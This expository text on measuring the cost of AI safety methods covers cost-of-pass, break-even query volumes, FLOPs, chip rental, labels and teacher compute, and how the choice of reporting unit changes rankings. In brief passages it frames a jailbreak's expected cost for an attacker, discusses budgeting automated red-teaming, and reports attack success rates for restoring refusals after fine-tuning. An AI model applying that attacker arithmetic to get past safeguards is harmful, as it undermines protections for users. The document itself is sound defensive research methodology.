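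Newer models can also use fewer tokens at a higher price per token. Epoch AI reports that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach a similar score in December. Token use fell by a factor of almost 9, but the dollar cost fell only by a factor of about 3 because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more.

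Zhu tracked list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for ability, using a scale based on 4,605 test scores. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% per year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% per year. Nearly all of the decline in the adjusted price came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and half of the decline occurred in two months. From January to July 2026, the adjusted price didn't fall. The size of the decline is uncertain. Handling errors in the ability scale in other ways, and leaving out six suspect tests, gave central estimates between roughly 29% and 59%.

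The paper's first version, from August 2026, included a result on the price per completed task, but the November revision withdrew it because the data don't establish it. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used per task, taken in July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. The estimates range from a fall in price to a rise, and all their intervals include no change, so tasks may still have been getting cheaper. Other researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few of the relevant models to test that.

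A uniform price cut doesn't change the ranking of two methods that use the same model in the same way, but a comparison between people and models goes out of date faster, because wages don't fall with the price of inference. Labelling an example three times with GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $1.08, roughly twice the $0.55 that three crowdworkers cost. If the price of that level of ability fell fivefold, the model's cost would drop to about $0.22.

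A dollar comparison therefore needs a date and the raw counts behind it: fresh, cached and output tokens, chip-hours and type of chip, labels, and hours of staff time. Readers can then recalculate the result at current prices or at their own. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish price and resource data for this reason. When *WorkFactory* lacks a price for a specific model, it assigns one price to models of similar size, so that cost differences between them mostly reflect token use.

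### Cost per success

Once everything has a price, a researcher can divide cost by results. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost-of-pass of a model on a problem as

$$v = \frac{C}{R},$$

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.04, because it needs two attempts on average. To estimate R, the researcher runs the model many times on the same problem. Erol and colleagues also include the price of hiring a qualified person, so the cheapest option for each problem can be a model or a human.

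Voting over three or four answers did not lower the cost-of-pass on any of six tests. One of the tests, BBQ, measures social bias, and the others cover mathematics and science. The result follows almost directly from the definition of cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt, C, divided by the chance that it is right, R. Sampling n answers costs nC, and the chance that at least one is right can't exceed nR. However well the system chooses among them, its cost-of-pass is at least nC/(nR), which equals C/R. The same argument applies to best-of-n, unless the answers share some of their cost, for example through a cached prompt.

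Cost-of-pass assumes that the user can recognise a wrong answer for free and try again. That may be true for a program with automatic tests, but not for a safeguard, because a harmful answer has already reached the user by the time it counts as a failure. Suppose method A costs $0.010 per harmful request and responds safely 90% of the time, while method B costs $0.015 and responds safely 99.9% of the time. A costs $0.011 per safe response and B costs $0.015, so A looks better on cost-of-pass even though it fails 100 times as often.

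A developer can avoid this by putting a price on failure. If each harmful answer causes H dollars of damage, A costs 0.010 + 0.1H dollars per request and B costs 0.015 + 0.001H. B is cheaper if H is more than about five cents. H is hard to estimate for serious harms, but any plausible value is above five cents, so B is cheaper in this example.

Cost-of-pass describes an attacker's position better than a defender's. An attacker can keep trying, can often tell when an attempt has worked, and loses little when one fails, as long as the provider doesn't suspend the account. If the attempts are independent, the expected cost of one successful jailbreak is the price of an attempt divided by its success rate.

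Money is also the natural unit for comparing people with AI agents, since people don't use tokens and an hour of an agent's work costs a different amount from an hour of a person's. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates an "affordable" time horizon, which is the length of the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Agents often do better than people when budgets are small but fall behind when they are large.

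These measures concern capability, but developers can use the same approach to compare human and automated red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave. A developer could give paid testers and an attack program equal budgets and count the distinct weaknesses each finds. The program's budget should include staff time spent checking its findings, and the developer should repeat the test at several budget levels.

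## Adding one-off and per-query costs: one comparison in six units

A method that uses compute only before deployment gets cheaper per query as more people use the model. A method that adds work to every query doesn't. To compare them in any unit, we have to say how many queries they will serve. If a method has a one-off cost F and adds a cost c to each query, its total cost after Q queries is

$$T(Q) = F + cQ .$$

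(F is a cost here, not the size of a classifier.) Methods A and B cost the same when $F_A + c_A Q = F_B + c_B Q$, which gives the break-even volume

$$Q^* = \frac{F_A - F_B}{c_B - c_A} .$$

The method with the lower one-off cost has the lower total cost below the break-even volume, and the method with the lower per-query cost has the lower total cost above it. If one method is lower on both, Q* is negative and that method has the lower total cost at every volume. The four costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all of them. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses this formula for AI agents, dividing the cost of collecting demonstrations from a strong model by the saving per episode. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) states its one-off cost in tokens.

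*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) calculates a break-even point in dollars for extracting facts from radiology reports, a task outside AI safety. Labelling 2,000 reports with GPT-4o and fine-tuning a model on them cost about $6. Each further report cost $0.00016 on a local chip, compared with $0.0024 through GPT-4o's standard service, so fine-tuning pays for itself after about 2,700 reports. The paper gives this as 900 reports a year because it spreads the $6 over three years. A hospital that replaced its model every year would need to process all 2,700 in one year to break even.

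### Three methods at the same level of safety

The following example is invented. A model with 8 billion parameters gives 500-token answers to 500-token prompts, and we assume that three methods would make it equally safe:

- Method A fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens. By the 6ND formula this takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and it adds nothing to a query.
- Method B draws four answers and shows the user the one that an existing 1-billion-parameter model scores as safest. The server reads the prompt once. The three extra answers take 24 TFLOP and the four scorings take 8, which adds 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs to each query.
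- Method C trains a 1-billion-parameter classifier on 1 billion tokens, for 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and runs it on every exchange, for 2 × 10¹² FLOPs per query.

The FLOP and money figures in the table leave out the ordinary answer, which all three methods need. The calls and samples include it.

| Unit | A: fine-tuning | B: best-of-4 | C: classifier | Cheapest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100 million | 0 | 1 billion | B, A, C |
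| Training FLOPs | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | B, A, C |
| Model calls per query | 1 | 8 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Samples per query | 1 | 4 | 1 | A and C, then B |
| Total FLOPs, 100,000 queries | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | B, A, C |
| Total FLOPs, 1 million queries | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | A, C, B |
| Wait for the first words | Under 0.1 s | 4 s | Under 0.1 s | A and C, then B |
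| Chip rental, 1 million queries | $22 | $148 | $37 | A, C, B |

B uses fewer total FLOPs than A below 150,000 queries (4.8 × 10¹⁸ divided by 3.2 × 10¹³), and A uses fewer above that. A service with 5,000 queries a day would reach 150,000 in a month. C uses fewer total FLOPs than B above 200,000 queries, but always more than A, because A needs fewer FLOPs than C both upfront and per query.

The waiting times are for an idle A100, with B's four answers written in parallel. If the server wrote them one after another, B's wait would be about 16 seconds. *EcoAlign* (2025) measured best-of-5 at 5.2 times the latency of a single answer and 5.6 times the cost, which suggests that it generated the five answers one after another. C's short wait assumes that the classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. If the classifier could check only the finished answer, C would be as slow as B.

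A break-even calculation assumes that both methods can reach the same target level of safety. If one can't, there is no break-even point. In *EcoAlign*'s tests, best-of-5 raised the safety score only from 55.2 to 58.8, while the paper's own method reached 91.8 at 31.9 times the cost of a single answer.

### Changing the speed, the price and the labels

The rental figures assume an A100 at $2 an hour that runs all work at 40% of its peak speed, or 120 trillion operations per second. Under that assumption every FLOP costs the same, so the ranking in dollars matches the ranking in FLOPs. In practice, chips are usually less efficient when generating text than when processing input. The table shows how the rental figures change if generation runs at a tenth of the assumed speed, or if the rental price doubles.

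| Chip price per hour | Writing speed (trillion operations per second) | B's rental at 1 million queries | A–B break-even | A–B break-even if A needs $100,000 of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 120 | $148 | 150,000 | 675 million |
| $4 | 120 | $296 | 150,000 | 338 million |
| $2 | 12 | $1,148 | 19,000 | 87 million |

If both methods spend money only on chips, the price of the chip cancels out of the break-even, but the speed doesn't, because only B writes extra text.

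Human labels change the comparison far more than slow writing or an expensive chip. Suppose people have to judge A's 100,000 training examples, at $1 each. At a million queries, A then costs $100,022 and B costs $148, although A uses less than a sixth of B's FLOPs. B would remain cheaper than A even with both slow writing and an expensive chip. C would cost $37 if its training text needed no human labels. If C needed the same labels as A, B would be the cheapest of the three.

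In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), labels also make up nearly all of the one-off cost. The paper compares fine-tuning a small local model with buying decisions from a commercial one. Training on 4,000 labels takes 17 seconds on one GPU, which costs about a cent at $2 an hour, while the labels would cost $400 at ten cents each. Under the paper's condition, fine-tuning saves money if the labels cost less than the purchased decisions they replace. But the local model needs 11,274 labels to become more accurate than the commercial one. A comparison at equal accuracy should therefore include the price of 11,274 labels in F, even if a developer could get a cheaper, less accurate model with 4,000.

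### What to count

The example leaves out several costs by assuming that B's scorer already exists, A's settings worked the first time, and nobody has replaced the protected model. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time and shows which method then uses the fewest total FLOPs.

| What the count includes | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| The original costs | B | A |
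| Training B's scorer, at the same cost as C's classifier | A | A |
| Ten full-size training runs for A, nine of them to find good settings | B | C |
| A second fine-tuning run, after a new model replaces the old one | B | C |
| A 70-billion-parameter model writing C's training text | B | A |

Writing C's text adds 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which moves C from second place to last at a million queries but doesn't change the winner.

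A developer who already owns the scorer can ignore the compute used to train it, since that compute can't be recovered, but a developer starting from nothing has to include it. When several projects use the same model, each can count part of its training compute. *GR-SAP*, for instance, spreads the compute for its safety examples over the tasks that reuse them. In our example, B keeps its lead at 100,000 queries only if its share of the scorer's training compute is less than about 27%.

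Counting the training of reused models can also change which published safety method uses less chip time. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) presents CAGE, which steers a model towards several goals as the model writes. The paper calls CAGE training-free because it reuses reward models that the researchers had trained for a rival method, GenARM, in 3.2 hours on one A100. CAGE takes 67 seconds per prompt. Another rival, PARM, needs 1.6 hours of training and then 14.3 seconds per prompt. If the reward models' training is left out, CAGE uses less chip time than PARM up to about 110 prompts. If it is included, PARM uses less at every volume. The paper's test had 1,000 prompts, so PARM used less time by either count, though CAGE achieved better trade-offs between the goals.

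Tuning runs are easy to leave out of the one-off cost because nobody deploys the models they produce. The radiology paper calculates its break-even from the one fine-tuning run it deployed and lists all 20 runs only as a memo. If each run had cost as much as the deployed one, including them all would raise the one-off cost from $6 to about $28 and the break-even from 900 to about 4,200 reports a year. A hospital needs to count the tuning runs only if it has to find its own recipe instead of copying the finished one.

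Retraining matters because Q should count only the queries served before the developer has to repeat the one-off work. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, the usual argument for ignoring training. They reply that new models appear quickly and that some services retrain constantly. In our example, A needs 150,000 queries on each protected model to beat B. C can keep its classifier when the model changes, if the classifier still works on the new model's answers. After one replacement, C uses fewer FLOPs than A up to 1.8 million queries.

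### When the teacher counts

The best evidence that a boundary can reverse a conclusion comes from outside safety. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distilling a student model from a teacher with ordinary training on text. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, fitted a formula that predicts the student's error, and used it to find the best student for each compute budget under four rules about what the budget must cover. The table applies these rules to an invented case in which an 8-billion-parameter teacher is trained on 160 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter student then learns from it on 100 billion tokens.

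| What the budget covers | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 0.6 × 10²¹ |
| The student's training and the teacher's outputs | 2.2 × 10²¹ |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 8.3 × 10²¹ |
| All three | 9.9 × 10²¹ |

The first rule fits a teacher whose outputs are already on file, and the second fits a trained teacher that still has to produce them. Under both rules, distillation gave the better student up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. When the compute total included the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave the better student. The experiments measured prediction error, not safety, but the question of which teacher compute to count also arises for Lee and colleagues' method of unlearning followed by distillation.

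Lawmakers face a version of this problem when they set rules for models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers count everything they spend on the way to the final system, including on teacher models. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, which V3 partly learned from. They would exclude resources that anyone can get for free, except perhaps those the same developer released shortly before.

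They would also let developers exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. Under that rule, the one-off costs of A and C could both be zero. The rule is reasonable for deciding which developers to regulate, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and C. What to include in the count depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

### SafeGene and the models that already exist

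Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task, such as sorting news articles, can weaken its refusals. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, June 2026) compares four ways of restoring them. An appendix ranks the methods by the extra work they need once the fine-tuned models exist. The attack success rates below are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four tasks and two sets of harmful requests. Without repair, the rate is 47.5%.

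| Method | Work done once | Work for each fine-tuned model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | Compares an aligned and an unaligned model | Corrects the weights without training | 40.6 |
| SafeMERGE | Trains a safe adapter | Merges selected layers | 37.8 |
| SaLoRA | Builds a safety module | Repeats the fine-tuning with a different trainer | 36.8 |
| SafeGene | Distils a reusable safety adapter | Adjusts one number for each selected layer | 33.8 |

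The appendix describes SafeLoRA as needing the least extra training and SaLoRA as poorly suited to repairing finished models. It gives no hours or FLOPs for this comparison, but the paper's settings allow a rough estimate. A fine-tuning run goes through 9,000 examples five times, or 45,000, and adjusting SafeGene's adapter takes 128 examples five times, or 640. SaLoRA therefore processes about 70 times as many examples per model as SafeGene, but SafeGene also has to distil its adapter once for each model family.

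If the developer hasn't fine-tuned anything yet, SaLoRA would replace a run that the developer needs anyway, so its extra cost would be the safety module plus whatever its trainer does beyond ordinary training. SafeGene would still add distillation and adjustment to the ordinary run, so SaLoRA might have the lower extra cost. Wang and colleagues openly state the appendix's boundary, and it is the right one for repairing models that developers keep updating, but a reader planning a first fine-tuning run can't use the resulting ranking.

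The count also leaves out two smaller costs. SafeLoRA needs no training or data only if an unaligned version of the model already exists. Wang and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning the aligned model on 320 harmful examples. They also tried several values between 50% and 100% for the share of SafeGene's layers to keep, and used 70%, while they ran the other methods on default settings.

The paper holds safety data equal by giving the same 3,000 examples to each of the three methods that need them. That comparison suits a team that is short of safety data, whether or not it already has its models.

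### Match on what is scarce

The practical rule is to hold equal the resource that is scarce for whoever will act on the result. In the invented example, different people should choose different methods:

| Who decides | What is scarce | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory whose training chips are all busy before a launch | Training FLOPs | B |
| A service that expects a million queries and already has the labels | Total FLOPs | A |
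| A company that would have to buy A's labels | Money | C, or B if C needs labels too |
| A chat product whose users leave if nothing appears | Waiting time | A or C |

Whoever chooses a method may not be the one who pays for it. The developer of an open-weight model pays for fine-tuning, but the people who download the model pay for best-of-4, so best-of-4 costs the developer nothing no matter how much those people spend on it.

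Researchers often don't know who will use their results. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) distinguishes researchers, who want to know which changes improve a model, from buyers, who want to know which product to use. It argues that parameter counts and FLOPs mislead buyers, who care only about dollars, and recommends publishing token counts next to dollar costs.

The same advice applies to a safety paper. For the invented example, the raw counts would fit in a small table:

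| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100 million (8B model) | None | 1 billion (1B model) |
| Extra tokens per query | None | 1,500 written (8B), 4,000 read (1B) | 1,000 read (1B) |
| Extra calls per query | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| A100-hours before deployment | 11 | 0 | 14 |
| A100-hours per million queries | 0 | 74 | 5 |
| Human labels | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

If a reader's only scorer has 8 billion parameters, B would need 64 TFLOP instead of 8 to read its 4,000 tokens. B would then add 88 TFLOP to each query, and the break-even point with A would fall to about 55,000 queries. The reader couldn't work this out from a single figure of 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

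Token counts have to be reported with the name of the model, because the price and computation per token vary between models. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per task as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much. Token counts also have to include everything a method reads and writes. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that refuses prompts classified as clearly unsafe and puts a safety report in front of all the others. The paper measures the overhead by the length of the report, which averages about 28 tokens from a guard model with 4 billion parameters and 303 from an agent that runs on DeepSeek-V3.2. This leaves out the prompts that the guard and the agent read, and the steps the agent takes before it writes the report. If the agent's model does ten times as much arithmetic per token as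 the guard, the agent uses about 110 times as many FLOPs for a report 11 times as long, not counting those earlier steps.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) separates its costs more carefully. It compares safety training methods at equal training time, and its own method allows the fewest successful attacks. It separately lists the cost of buying example answers from a commercial model, which is zero for its own method. The paper explains that this figure excludes the answers the model generates during training, the training itself, and collecting and translating the prompts.

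A paper should also report whether its ranking holds in a second unit, preferably one with a very different conversion factor. For A and B at a million queries, instead of just calling one method "cheaper", it could say: "A uses fewer FLOPs and costs less in chip rental, even if writing runs ten times slower than we assumed. If A's labels cost more than about $130, B costs less at our assumed speed." The $130 is B's chip cost of $148 minus A's $22, rounded.

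### Picking the favourable unit

One objection to listing many units is that it gives researchers more chances to find one in which their method wins. In the invented example, a paper promoting B could report training FLOPs, one promoting A could report total FLOPs at a million queries, and one promoting C could report money with the cost of A's labels included, all without giving a false number. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers can misrepresent a model's efficiency in this way without meaning to.

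Researchers can guard against this by writing down the unit, the boundary, the expected number of queries and the target level of safety before they run the experiment. They would then report the comparison on those terms first, whatever the result, and put any later calculations under a separate heading.

Committing to a unit in advance works less well for cost than for most experimental results, because researchers can often tell from the formulas which method will win. Anyone who knows that B needs no training also knows that it will win on training FLOPs. A researcher could fix that unit before running anything and still have picked it because B wins on it. The commitment means more if somebody else chooses the unit, such as the organisers of a shared test or the team that will deploy the method. Otherwise, researchers can state in the paper whose decision the unit is meant to inform,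 so that readers can judge whether it fits.

Reporting a second unit also makes selective choices harder to hide. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute for a similar reason. A developer can lower a project's cost by replacing human data with machine-written data, or lower its compute by doing the opposite, but staying under both limits is harder.

*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) applies this kind of discipline to its own method, which uses a cheap model to search for a good prompt and then gives the prompt to a stronger model. The search costs less, but the prompt it finds may be longer, and the extra tokens would add to the cost of every query. The paper calculates how many queries it would take to use up the saving. Caching the prompt doesn't always help the method, so the paper gives the break-even volumes with and without caching.
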